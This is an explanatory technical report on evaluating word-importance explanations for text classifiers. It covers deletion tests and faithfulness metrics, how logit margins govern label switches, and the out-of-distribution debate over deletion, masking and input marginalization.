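In their proof, Shanklin and colleagues use an input with four features, which we can think of as tokens. The complete text has a score of 20, and deleting tokens 1 to 4 one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, using the two top-ranked tokens in each as its rationale.

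| Attribution scores | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | tokens 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | tokens 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | tokens 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion. The one in the first row is leave-one-out, and it comes first on infidelity and last on the other two. The rankings reverse because deleting tokens 3 and 4 separately lowers the score by 2 and 1 points, but deleting them together lowers it by 19, which no list of single-deletion effects can show. The example is artificial, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen with real classifiers. Still, this one occurs with only four tokens and a score that never falls when a token is added.

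Shanklin and colleagues think the criteria measure different things, so their disagreement can't be resolved by finding the accurate one and dropping the rest. "Faithful" means that an explanation is accurate about the model, but a list of important words can be read in different ways. It could mean that the prediction depends on these words, that these words would be enough for it, or that deleting each one would change the score by the stated amount. Each reading needs its own test, and the choice between them has to depend on how people use the explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise concludes that no single evaluation metric is enough for all tasks.

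Shanklin and colleagues give the example of credit refusals, where the lender must state its principal reasons. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley-value method splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But if factors are changed one at a time, as in a deletion test, correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use lowers the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to look for it.

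That favors changing one factor at a time when the purpose is to tell people what they could correct. But Shanklin and colleagues give a case against making this a general rule. If a lender applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter in a test that changes one at a time.

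## Why do small logit margins make label switches more common?

A deletion switches the label when it moves the score across the decision boundary. The logit margin is the score's starting distance from that boundary, so deleting a weak token can be enough when the margin is small, while deleting even the strongest token in the text may not be enough when it is large.

### The switch condition

Take a two-class model with a single logit $z$ and a threshold of zero. The score of the predicted label is $|z|$ for the full text, whichever label that is, and $|z| - d$ after a deletion with effect $d$. The label switches when the new score falls below zero:

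$$d > |z|$$

An experimenter who has recorded only the raw logits, $z$ before the deletion and $z'$ after it, can write the same condition as

$$\text{sign}(z) \times (z - z') > |z|$$

where $\text{sign}(z)$ is 1 for a positive logit and −1 for a negative one. The only exception is a new logit of exactly zero, where the label depends on how the programmer chose to break ties.

The right-hand side is never negative, but deleting a token that opposes the predicted label has a negative effect, so it can't switch the label, however strong the token is. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) states the same rule for paraphrases meant to fool a financial sentiment classifier. The paraphrase has to lower a positive score or raise a negative one, and a change in the other direction moves the text further from the boundary.

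The role of the margin is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where each word adds a fixed number to the logit. Suppose that "superb" adds 2.0, "moving" and "witty" add 1.5 each, "thin" adds −1.2, and every text's logit includes a constant bias of 0.2. Text A contains "superb" and "thin", so its logit is 1.0. Text B contains all four words, so its logit is 4.0. The classifier labels both texts positive.

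| Deleted word | Deletion effect | New logit, text A | New logit, text B |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 2.0 | −1.0 (switch) | 2.0 |
| thin | −1.2 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| moving | 1.5 | – | 2.5 |
| witty | 1.5 | – | 2.5 |

Deleting "superb" switches the label of text A but not of text B, although the classifier treats the word identically in both. The switch indicator correctly shows that the label of text A depends on "superb" and the label of text B doesn't. But people usually read an importance score as how much weight the classifier gives a word, and the indicator is wrong if read that way.

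### More than two classes

With several logits, the winning class has to stay ahead of every rival. Write $\Delta_k$ for the change in the logit of class $k$, meaning its value after the deletion minus its value before. The label switches when, for at least one rival $j$,

$$\Delta_j - \Delta_{\hat{y}} > z_{\hat{y}} - z_j$$

The left-hand side is the amount by which the rival gains on the original winner, and the right-hand side is the rival's original deficit. In the earlier three-class example, the winner's logit rose from 2.0 to 2.1 and the runner-up's rose from 1.0 to 2.5. The runner-up gained 1.4 on the winner, which was more than its deficit of 1.0, so the label switched.

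The logit margin $m$ is the gap between the winning class and its closest rival, so a deletion can't switch the label unless some rival gains at least $m$ on the winner. A gain larger than $m$ is not always enough, because the class that gains may have started further back. If the logits are 3, 2 and −4, the margin is 1, but the third class can gain 5 on the winner and still be 2 behind. With several classes, the rule about opposing tokens is that a deletion can't switch the label if no rival gains on the winner.

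Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, turn this into a bound that needs only the overall size of the change. They measure that size as $\|\Delta\|_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the logits. If the label switches, then

$$m \leq |\Delta_{\hat{y}}| + \max_{j \neq \hat{y}} |\Delta_j| \leq \sqrt{2}\, \|\Delta\|_2$$

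The proof takes three steps.

1. After a switch, some class $j^*$ has a logit at least as high as the original winner's, so $z_{j^*} + \Delta_{j^*} \geq z_{\hat{y}} + \Delta_{\hat{y}}$. Rearranging gives $z_{\hat{y}} - z_{j^*} \leq \Delta_{j^*} - \Delta_{\hat{y}}$.
2. The margin is the smallest deficit of any rival, so $m \leq z_{\hat{y}} - z_{j^*}$. Hence $m \leq \Delta_{j^*} - \Delta_{\hat{y}} \leq |\Delta_{j^*}| + |\Delta_{\hat{y}}|$, and replacing $|\Delta_{j^*}|$ with the largest such change among the rivals gives the first inequality.
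3. Call the two terms of that sum $a$ and $b$. Because $(a - b)^2$ is never negative, $(a + b)^2 \leq 2(a^2 + b^2)$. The squares $a^2$ and $b^2$ are two of the terms that add up to $\|\Delta\|_2^2$, so $a + b \leq \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$.

No constant smaller than $\sqrt{2}$ would work. For example, the margin could be 2, and an edit could lower the top logit by 1 and raise the second-highest by 1, with no other changes. Then $\|\Delta\|_2 = \sqrt{2}$, the bound equals 2, and the two classes tie.

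Kalita and Singh study image classifiers, but the proof assumes nothing about the classifier or the edit, so it also applies to deleting a token. The label can switch only if the margin was within the bound, but a margin that small does not guarantee a switch.

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, give two similar conditions. One replaces the bound with $2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute change in any logit. The other uses the largest change minus the smallest, which ignores any amount the edit adds equally to every logit. In the three-class example, suppose the third logit doesn't move. The margin was 1.0, the largest change minus the smallest is 1.5, Kalita and Singh's bound is 2.1, and $2\varepsilon$ is 3.0. All three bounds must exceed the margin when the label switches, but a looser bound also fails to rule out a switch in more texts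 whose labels wouldn't change. The bounds are useful for identifying safe labels before running a deletion, and are unnecessary once an experimenter has run it and recorded all the logits, because the new label is then known.

### From one deletion to a switch rate

The condition concerns a single deletion. How often it holds over many deletions depends on how the effects are spread. Suppose that deletion effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, whatever the margin. The probability of a switch is then the area of the distribution above $|z|$:

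$$P(d > |z|) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{|z|}{0.5}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The last column of the table gives the chance that a 20-token text has at least one switching deletion, on the further assumption that the effects are independent.

| Margin | Margin in standard deviations | Deletions that switch the label | Texts with at least one switch |
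|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 16% | 97% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.3% | 37% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.003% | 0.06% |

Doubling the margin from 0.5 to 1 divides the switch rate by about seven, and doubling it again divides the rate by about 700. A modest difference in margins can therefore produce a very large difference in switch rates, even when the deletion effects are the same.

The example assumes that deletion effects are normally distributed and don't depend on the margin, and both assumptions are open to doubt. If a few words have much larger effects than the rest, the distribution has heavier tails than a normal one, and the switch rate falls more slowly as the margin grows. The effects may also grow with the margin. In a linear classifier, the logit is the sum of the words' contributions and the bias, so a text with a wide margin is more likely to contain words with large effects. In the extreme case, the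 whole margin comes from one word, and deleting it switches the label at any margin.

The condition $d > |z|$ is arithmetic, but whether small margins go with more switches depends on how margins and deletion effects vary together in real classifiers. Kalita and Singh similarly note that when the change is measured on the same pair of inputs, their bound guarantees that no label switches if the margin is above it, so checking this can reveal a programming error but can't count as evidence.

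### What counts as a small margin

A small logit means an uncertain prediction when the classifier has a single logit and a threshold of zero. With several logits, uncertainty depends only on the differences between them. Logits of 9.1 and 9.0 are large, but their margin is 0.1, while logits of 0.2 and −3.8 have a margin of 4. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor which deletions switch the label.

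The scale of the logits is arbitrary too. If a developer multiplies all the logits by 10, the margins and the deletion effects both grow tenfold, and the same deletions switch the same labels. Text A then has a logit of 10, which looks very safe, but deleting "superb" changes it by 20. A margin is therefore small or large only relative to the deletion effects in the same model. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari remove part of this arbitrariness by scaling the final layer's weights to a length of one, so that the margin becomes the distance from the text's internal representation to the boundary. But each model has its own representation space, so distances still can't be compared across models.

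Developers rescale logits with temperature scaling, which divides them all by a constant so that the model's confidence better matches its accuracy. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied it to six language models that chose among fixed answers to French questions. For Gemma-3-27B on lightly altered texts, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.7 to 3.7 percentage points, while accuracy stayed at 78.07%. Temperature scaling doesn't change the labels, but it does change which texts fall under a rule such as "probability below 0.6 counts as uncertain".

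With a probability threshold $\tau$ other than 0.5, the boundary lies at the logit

$$t = \ln \frac{\tau}{1 - \tau}$$

and the margin becomes $|z - t|$. At a threshold of 0.9, $t$ is about 2.2. Text A, with its logit of 1.0, is now negative, and deleting "superb" only takes it further from the boundary. Text B is still positive, but its margin has fallen from 4.0 to 1.8, and deleting "superb" takes its logit to 2.0, just below the threshold. The word now switches the label of text B and not of text A, which reverses the earlier result without any change to the classifier's weights.

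### Evidence from real classifiers

An October 2026 search found no study that plots label switches after single-token deletions against the original logit, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from studies that edit the input in other ways and from one that deletes words but doesn't count switches.

Kasa and colleagues trained 180 text classifiers built on BERT or GPT-2, then kept the text and the trained models fixed and changed only how the computer ran them. One change was to use bf16, a number format that keeps fewer digits and so produces larger rounding errors. Under bf16, 30.6% of labels changed when the margin was below 0.01, compared with 0.18% when it was 0.25 or more. Repeating a run with the same settings gave identical logits, so the label changes came from the settings and not from chance.

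The paper is not quite clear about the units of its margins. The graph's caption calls them logit margins, but the passage that gives the two rates calls them only "margins" and then discusses probabilities. For a two-class model, the choice of unit changes the scale but not the order of the texts. A probability margin of 0.25 (0.625 against 0.375) corresponds to a logit margin of about 0.51. With either unit, the top band starts close to the decision boundary and includes all larger margins. The same passage also mentions a widest-margin group in which no label changes, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.18% rate unless that group is narrower than the top band.

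More important for the deletion test, this experiment perturbs only the numerical computation. It removes no tokens, and most of the changes in the logits are tiny. Kasa and colleagues also tested an edit that changes the model's input. Systems often pad texts with filler tokens so that texts processed together have the same length. In the GPT-2 classifiers they tested, padding on the left shifts the position number of every real token, so the model adds different position information to each. At logit margins of 4 or more, this still changed 51 of 46,006 labels in two-class tasks and 312 of 74,745 in tasks with more classes. At the same margins, changing the number format or the hardware changed no labels in 3.65 million comparisons.

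Deletion is more like the padding change than like rounding. It removes information, and in models that number positions it also lowers the position of every later token by one. So we should expect some deletions to switch labels even at wide margins, and switch rates to fall less steeply as margins widen than the drop from 30.6% to 0.18%.

Yu and colleagues edited the text itself by removing apostrophes or accents or adding keyboard typos, changing up to about 10% of the words. For each model, they sorted the questions it had originally answered correctly into four equal groups by the probability margin between its two most likely answers. In all six models, the group with the smallest margins had the highest share of answers that became wrong, under both light and heavy editing. This is the best evidence here on language models used as classifiers. However, it leaves out questions the models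 originally got wrong, and a typo in "école" removes much less information than deleting the word.

Kalita and Singh tested several kinds of image classifier with six mild edits, such as rotating an image by two degrees or making it slightly brighter. In the convolutional networks, the size of the change in the logits was almost uncorrelated with the original margin (a rank correlation of −0.02), and the images whose labels switched were mostly those with small margins. The normal-distribution example also assumes that the size of an edit's effect doesn't depend on the margin, but the finding may not carry over to deletion. Brightening affects every image in much the same way, whereas deleting the word that provides most of the evidence is very different from deleting "the".

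*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found a weak to moderate relation, with no consistent direction, between a model's original confidence and how well its prediction withstood word deletion. The paper studies models that assign users' requests to categories such as "calendar_set". For 1,000 requests, it deleted words in order of importance, as measured by single-word deletion, and calculated the area under the curve of the remaining probability. If confident predictions were harder to undo, a higher original probability would go with a larger area. The rank correlations were 0.25 for a fine-tuned model on Portuguese requests, −0.38 for the same model without fine-tuning, and −0.13 and 0.09 for two models on English requests.

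This isn't a direct test of the switch condition, since the area depends on cumulative deletion and on probabilities. But two of the Portuguese requests show that a confident prediction can still depend on one word. One prediction had a probability of 0.997, and deleting the word "horária" lowered it by 0.995. Another had a probability of 0.9999, and no single deletion changed the prediction. The first prediction's log-odds against all the other categories together were about 5.8, and deleting "horária" lowered them by about 12. The margin determines how large a deletion effect has to be to cause a switch, but it is a poor guide to whether the text contains a word with an effect that large.

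### Text length and class balance

Longer texts tend to have wider margins when evidence adds up across words. If each word adds 0.2 to the logit, a text of 5 words has a logit of 1 and a text of 50 words has a logit of 10, but deleting a word still changes the logit by only 0.2. But a longer text also has more words to delete, and any one deletion may switch the label. As texts get longer, the share of deletions that switch the label can therefore fall while the share of texts with at least one switch rises.

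Margins are also misleading when a classifier averages word scores instead of adding them. If the scores in a 20-word text sum to 4, the logit is 4 in a classifier that adds and 0.2 in one that averages (leaving out the bias). Both classifiers give the same label after every deletion, because a sum and an average always have the same sign. The smaller margin doesn't make label switches more common here, since averaging shrinks the deletion effects too.

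The published results fit the expectation that single words matter less in long texts. Pham and colleagues found that deleting one token lowered accuracy by about 1 to 4 points on three tasks, and the drop was near the bottom of that range on MultiRC, the task with long reading passages. A drop in accuracy understates the switch rate, because a label that goes from wrong to right cancels one that goes from right to wrong. *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (2023) replaced whichever word had the largest estimated effect in each text. This switched fewer than 10% of the labels on its longer texts, which were reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. Neither study isolates length, because the long texts came from different datasets than the short ones.

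A better design shortens the same texts, as Kasa and colleagues did to study rounding errors. They cut 256 film reviews to lengths between 32 and 256 tokens and compared bf16 runs at different batch sizes. As the reviews got longer, the largest change in the logits rose from 0.41 to 1.53, and the number of changed labels rose from 2 to 7. This happened because the classifier adds up a score for every token, and each score has its own rounding error. Single-token deletion removes one token whatever the text's length, so we can't apply this result to it. Measuring how length affects the deletion test would require repeating the design with deletions.

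Class balance shifts the margins too. By Bayes' rule, the logit of an ideal two-class classifier is the sum of the evidence in the text and a term for how common the classes are:

$$z = \ln \frac{P(x \mid \text{positive})}{P(x \mid \text{negative})} + \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{positive}}}{\pi_{\text{negative}}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of each class in the training data. If 90% of the training texts are positive, the second term is about 2.2. Take two texts with equally strong evidence, one at +3 and one at −3. Their logits are 5.2 and −0.8. Deleting a token with an effect of 1 switches the label of the negative text but not of the positive one, although with balanced classes both would have had a margin of 3. The overall switch rate would mostly describe the positive texts, since there are so many more of them, so it makes sense to report a rate for each predicted label.

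Kalita and Singh measured a shift of this kind on retinal images. In the training data, 47.2% of the images were normal and 8.0% showed drusen, a type of deposit under the retina, while in the test data each of the four classes made up a quarter. The models labeled only 14% of the drusen images correctly on average, and their wrong labels on these images were as stable under mild edits as any others. Kalita and Singh then corrected the logits by adding the logarithm of each class's share in the test data and subtracting the logarithm of its share in the training data. This raised the drusen logit by about 1.8 relative to the normal logit, and the models then labeled 53% of the drusen images correctly. A label that stays the same under every edit can therefore still be wrong, and its stability may come from the class proportions in the training data.

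### Comparing switch rates and reporting margin bands

When researchers compare explanation methods on one classifier and one set of texts, the margins are the same for every method, so they can't explain why one method's top-ranked tokens switch more labels than another's. In a two-class model, the method with more switches is the one whose top-ranked tokens more often have effects larger than the margin.

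Differences in margin can affect comparisons of label switches between models, classes or datasets. Kasa and colleagues made the same change to the runs of one type of classifier on two sets of film reviews. It changed 2 of 64 labels when there were two classes and 4 or 5 of 64 when there were five, even though the logits moved only about half as far in the five-class task. They attribute this to narrower margins, since more classes share the probability. The counts are small, but the difference is in the direction expected from the switch condition.

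Kalita and Singh found a larger contrast in image classifiers. They measured how far mild edits moved the logits on a separate set of images, and used those measurements to set a cutoff for the margin. An image with a margin above the cutoff counted as certified, and the probability that an image would be certified and still switch labels was at most 5%. They could certify 63.5% of the images in one dataset with transformers, but only 1.2% in another with convolutional networks, because the margins in the first case were much larger relative to the effects of the edits.

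The remedy is to report switches by margin band.

1. Calculate each text's margin from the original run, before deleting anything.
2. Fix the bands before looking at the switches, and use the same bands for everything in the comparison.
3. For each band, give the number of texts, the switch rate for the tokens under test and the switch rate for random tokens.
4. If the classes are unbalanced, do this separately for each predicted label.

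The table applies this to one invented classifier and two invented datasets of 1,000 texts each. For simplicity, each band has the same switch rate in both datasets.

| Logit margin | Switch rate, top-ranked token | Switch rate, random token | Texts in dataset 1 | Texts in dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 45% | 12% | 100 | 400 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 20% | 3% | 200 | 300 |
| 1 to 2 | 5% | 0.5% | 300 | 200 |
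| 2 or more | 0% | 0% | 400 | 100 |

Without the bands, deleting the top-ranked token switches 10% of the labels in dataset 1 and 25% in dataset 2. The whole difference comes from how many texts are near the boundary, because within every band the two datasets have the same switch rate. A reader who saw only the pooled rates would wrongly conclude that the classifier depends more heavily on single words in dataset 2, or that the explanation method works better there. When the band rates differ between datasets, pooling can even reverse which dataset has the higher rate. An experimenter can get one number per dataset by averaging the band rates with fixed weights. With equal weights, the average is 17.5% for both datasets.

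Bands in raw logits can't be compared between two models, because the scales differ. One solution is to divide each margin by the standard deviation of that model's deletion effects, as in the second column of the normal-distribution table. This cancels any common factor in the logits, but it can also hide a real difference. If one model depends more on single words, its deletion effects are larger relative to its margins, so its texts move into lower bands while the switch rates within the bands may stay the same. The results should therefore include the number of texts in each band as well as the switch rates. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem of scale more simply, by sorting each model's predictions into four equal groups. But the lowest quarter for a confident model may have wider margins than the second quarter for an uncertain one.

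Each margin band also needs enough texts. Deletions from the same text share a margin and most of their words, so 2,000 deletions from 100 texts provide less information than 2,000 deletions from 2,000 texts, and error bars should be calculated with the text as the sampling unit. Even if a band shows no switches, its true switch rate could be as high as about 0.7% with 400 texts, or about 3% with 100 texts, at the 95% confidence level.

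## Does a switch show that the token mattered, or that the text was damaged?

Deleting a word often leaves a sentence that nobody would write. Fine-tuned classifiers usually learn from complete sentences, so the shortened one may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training examples. When the label switches, the deletion may have removed information the classifier depended on, or the classifier may just handle broken text badly.

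*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) illustrates the worry with an imaginary sentiment classifier that labels every ungrammatical text negative. The classifier correctly labels "It's a masterpiece." positive. Deleting any word that the grammar requires switches the label to negative, whatever the word means. In a negative review, the same kind of deletion leaves the label unchanged. A deletion test would suggest that the classifier depends on almost every word in positive reviews and on hardly any in negative ones.

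### What one deletion changes

Deleting a token removes its meaning, which is the change the experimenter wants to study. But it also shortens the text, shifts the later tokens, and can break the grammar.

An example from Pham and colleagues shows a switch that comes from lost meaning. The task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The first sentence is "Two women having drinks and smoking cigarettes at the bar." and the second is "Two women are at a bar." The researchers deleted each of the 18 tokens in turn, and the label switched only once, from entailment to neutral, when "women" was deleted from the first sentence. Neutral is the right answer for the shortened pair, because "two" could now be any two people. Deleting "bar" from the second sentence lowered the probability of entailment from 0.99 to 0.54.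 That drop is harder to interpret, because "Two women are at a ." has no clear right answer.

Deleting some words damages grammar more than deleting others. Removing "very" from "a very good film" leaves normal English, but removing "film" doesn't. Nouns and verbs can therefore look more important than adverbs partly because deleting them is more likely to break the grammar. But if the classifier's task is to judge grammar, broken grammar is a legitimate reason for the label to switch.

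In models that number their tokens, a change in position can affect the label. In the padding experiment by Kasa and colleagues, shifting the position numbers switched a few labels, even at wide margins, without removing any words. Text length can also affect the label in a classifier that averages word scores. Suppose the scores of 20 words add up to 4 and the bias is −0.205. The logit is 4/20 − 0.205 = −0.005, so the label is negative. Deleting a word with a score of zero, which carries no evidence for either label, changes the logit to 4/19 − 0.205, or about 0.006, and the label switches to positive. Deleting such a word can switch the label only very close to the decision boundary.

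### Other ways to remove a token

Experimenters can avoid some of these side effects by leaving something in the token's place, but each substitute has its own drawback.

| Operation | Later tokens | What takes the token's place | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Move up by one | Nothing | Often breaks the grammar and joins words that were apart |
| Unknown or padding token | Stay in place | A symbol without a meaning of its own | Rarely or never appears there in training texts |
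| Mask token | Stay in place | A symbol for a hidden word | Familiar from BERT's original training, but usually absent from fine-tuning |
| Zero vector | Stay in place | Zeros instead of the numbers that represent the token | No real token looks like this to the model |
| Attention masking | Stay in place | The token itself, which the attention layers ignore | The model has not learned to work with such gaps |
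| Language-model replacement | Usually stay in place | A different word | The new word brings its own meaning |

"Zero" can mean two things in this literature. Some papers replace the token's vector with zeros, while others insert the token whose number in the vocabulary is zero, which for BERT is the padding token.

The operations can give different results for the same sentence. Harbecke and Alt used a RoBERTa classifier that correctly labeled "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. They removed each word in three ways and measured the drop in the probability of "negative". The largest drop was about 1 with deletion, 0.76 with replacements from a language model, and 0.35 with the unknown token. A drop of about 1 means the probability fell from near 1 to near 0, so at least one deletion switched the label. Replacing a word with the unknown token never switched it, because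 the probability stayed at about 0.65 or higher.

The word "forced" scored high only with language-model replacements. Harbecke and Alt sampled 100 words for its position and list the 16 most frequent, which account for 43 of the samples. In 19 of those 43, the label switched to positive. The probability of "negative" was 0.0007 with "warm" and 1 with "cold". But "warm" is itself evidence for a positive label, so the high score for "forced" reflects the replacement words' own effect on the label as well as the loss of "forced".

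### The case for realistic replacements

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) argued in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* that damage to the text makes unimportant tokens look important. In their example, a classifier labeled "It's also, clearly, great fun." positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with the padding token lowered the probability to 0.890. This is a drop of about 1.75 in logits, enough to switch the label of a text whose margin was smaller than that. Replacing the same comma with the word "a" lowered the probability only to 0.977.

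Their remedy, input marginalization, averages the classifier's output over the words that could plausibly fill the gap:

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{v \in V} q(v \mid x_{-i}) \; p(y \mid x_{i \to v})$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary, $x_{i \to v}$ is the text with word $v$ in position $i$, and $q(v \mid x_{-i})$ is the probability that a language model (here BERT) assigns to $v$ in that position. The average includes the original word. The attribution score is the drop in log-odds from the original probability to this average.

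An unlikely replacement has little effect on the average. Replacing the comma with "not" lowered the probability of a positive label to 0.457, which switched the label, but BERT gave "not" a likelihood of only 0.002.

Running the classifier on all 30,522 words in BERT's vocabulary would be slow, so Kim and colleagues kept only words with a likelihood above 0.00001. That left 791 candidates per position on average, and the scores correlated almost perfectly with those from the full vocabulary. A 20-token sentence still needs nearly 16,000 classifier runs, compared with 21 for a deletion test.

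Kim and colleagues compared their method, input marginalization, with padding-token replacement on film reviews from SST-2. Words that human annotators had marked as neutral got an average score of 0.053 with input marginalization and 0.175 with padding. They also replaced the top-ranked tokens one after another with words drawn from BERT, up to 20% of the text, and measured the area under the curve of the remaining probability. A smaller area is better because it means the probability fell faster. The area was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for the unknown token and 0.528 for padding. They did not include plain deletion in the comparison.

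Input marginalization also tests something different from deletion, because it compares a word with its likely alternatives instead of removing it. Kim and colleagues found that "bit", used to soften "disappointing", counted as evidence against a negative label, because stronger words such as "very" could have appeared in its place. This result is useful, but it describes the effect of "bit" only relative to those alternatives.

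Harbecke and Alt independently developed nearly the same method and found that its scores correlated with those from deletion at 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for sentiment and 0.25 for judging grammar. The choice of operation therefore affects the scores a lot, but a low correlation doesn't show which operation is right.

### Hase, Xie and Bansal's argument

Critics of deletion often say that we can't tell whether the output changed because information is missing or because the input is unusual. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this argument too weak. They say the cause is clear for a single trained model, because the experimenter replaced some tokens and that changed the output. If the edited text had been in-distribution, the training data would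 have been different, and so would the model.

Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an importance score to reflect how the model has learned to treat words as evidence. But on inputs unlike the training data, the output also depends on things the model never learned from data, such as its random starting weights and the settings its developer chose. They call the resulting explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

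They give the example of a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To measure a word's importance, an experimenter replaces it with the mask token, so every importance score depends on the classifier's output for a lone mask. Because the training data contained no masks, that output depends largely on the classifier's random initialization.

The argument is strongest when little of the text remains. A 20-token review with one token deleted still shares 19 tokens with a normal sentence, so what the model learned should have much more influence on the output, though the size of the difference has to be measured.

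Hase and colleagues tested five removal operations on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, training ten models of each type on each of two datasets. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and treated a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the texts were less out-of-distribution. Attention masking and the mask token reduced accuracy the least. With RoBERTa on SST-2, deletion reduced accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than attention masking. With BERT on SST-2, zero vectors reduced it by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token. Averaging over language-model replacements was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operation, even though its texts should look the most natural.

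That last result may be weak evidence about realism, because accuracy can also fall when a fluent replacement changes the text's meaning and the old label no longer fits. The comparison was also uneven. According to the *Supplement to “The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods”*, the other operations used a majority vote over ten random removals per text, while replacement used only one removal because it was so slow.

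As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on incomplete texts too. For each training text, they add a second version with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This improved accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal operations. It lowered accuracy on complete texts by about 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets. They can't guarantee that this training removes all influence of the random initialization.

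Training on incomplete texts also lowered many deletion scores. On the question-answering dataset BoolQ, random search for the best-scoring explanation reached a comprehensiveness of 55.8 percentage points with ordinary models and 31.6 with the retrained ones. Hase and colleagues conclude that scores from ordinary models are inflated, because it is easier to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 with texts it has not been trained to handle. The retrained models may instead depend less on particular words, because they were trained on texts with words missing. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. The training also doesn't cover single-token deletion directly, since every incomplete text is missing at least half of its tokens.

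### The reply in "Double Trouble"

Pham and colleagues tested whether realistic replacements improve on deletion. They fine-tuned BERT classifiers on SST-2, on the sentence pairs of e-SNLI and on the reading-comprehension dataset MultiRC. They first reproduced Kim and colleagues' result, then added plain deletion as an explanation method and a deletion score, which deletes the top-ranked tokens instead of replacing them. The table shows the area under the probability curve, where lower is better.

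| How the test removes tokens | Input marginalization | Padding token | Unknown token | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes them (SST-2) | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | **0.424** |
| Deletes them (e-SNLI) | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | **0.251** |
| Replaces them using BERT (SST-2) | **0.492** | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| Replaces them using BERT (e-SNLI) | **0.282** | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |

Input marginalization scores best when the test replaces tokens and worst when it deletes them, while deletion scores best when the test deletes. The pattern on SST-2 was the same when the replacements came from RoBERTa instead of BERT. Pham and colleagues conclude that explanation methods score better on tests that use the same removal operation, and that this bias also affects comprehensiveness and sufficiency. So neither Kim and colleagues' result, which favors input marginalization, nor the results of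 the deletion tests, which favor deletion, can show which method is more faithful. *ICE* (2026) also reports reversals between deletion and replacement, so the problem remains.

To avoid this bias, Pham and colleagues used ROAR and trained five new models on SST-2 texts with the top-ranked tokens removed. The table shows the models' average accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking. With no tokens removed, accuracy was 92.62%.

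| Ranking | 10% of tokens deleted | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 74.59 | 68.94 | 67.89 |
| Input marginalization | 76.22 | 70.07 | 66.54 |
| Random | 89.22 | 87.75 | 85.62 |

Deletion and input marginalization both find far more informative tokens than chance. Deletion was significantly better at 10% (p = 0.037), but this is weak evidence in its favor because the other five comparisons showed no significant difference. In three of the six comparisons, the tokens were replaced instead of deleted. Pham and colleagues limited input marginalization to BERT's ten most likely words per position, but it still took about ten times as many classifier runs as deletion, with no visible improvement.

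### Predictable words

Pham and colleagues also found a weakness in input marginalization. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 based on the other words. The average over replacements is therefore almost the same as the classifier's output for the original sentence, so "hot" gets a score near zero even if the classifier relies on it.

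Write $q$ for the likelihood of the original word, $p$ for the classifier's probability for the original text and $r$ for its average probability over the other candidates. The marginalized probability is $qp + (1-q)r$, and the drop is

$$p - [qp + (1-q)r] = (1-q)(p - r) \leq 1 - q$$

For "hot", the drop can't exceed 0.0003. In a two-class model, the label can't switch when $qp$ is above 0.5, because the averaged probability also stays above 0.5. BERT gave "stepping" in "a good stepping stone" a likelihood of 0.979, so replacing that word through input marginalization can switch the label only if the original probability was below about 0.51.

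Such words are common. BERT's first guess matched the original word 49% of the time on SST-2, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC, and BERT gave the correctly guessed words an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. Pham and colleagues infer that a typical predictable word scores at most about 0.19. That limit applies to differences in probability, but their scores are in log-odds, and a fall in probability from 0.9999 to 0.81 lowers the log-odds by about 11. The near-zero result is therefore well supported for words such as "hot", but not for every word BERT guesses correctly.

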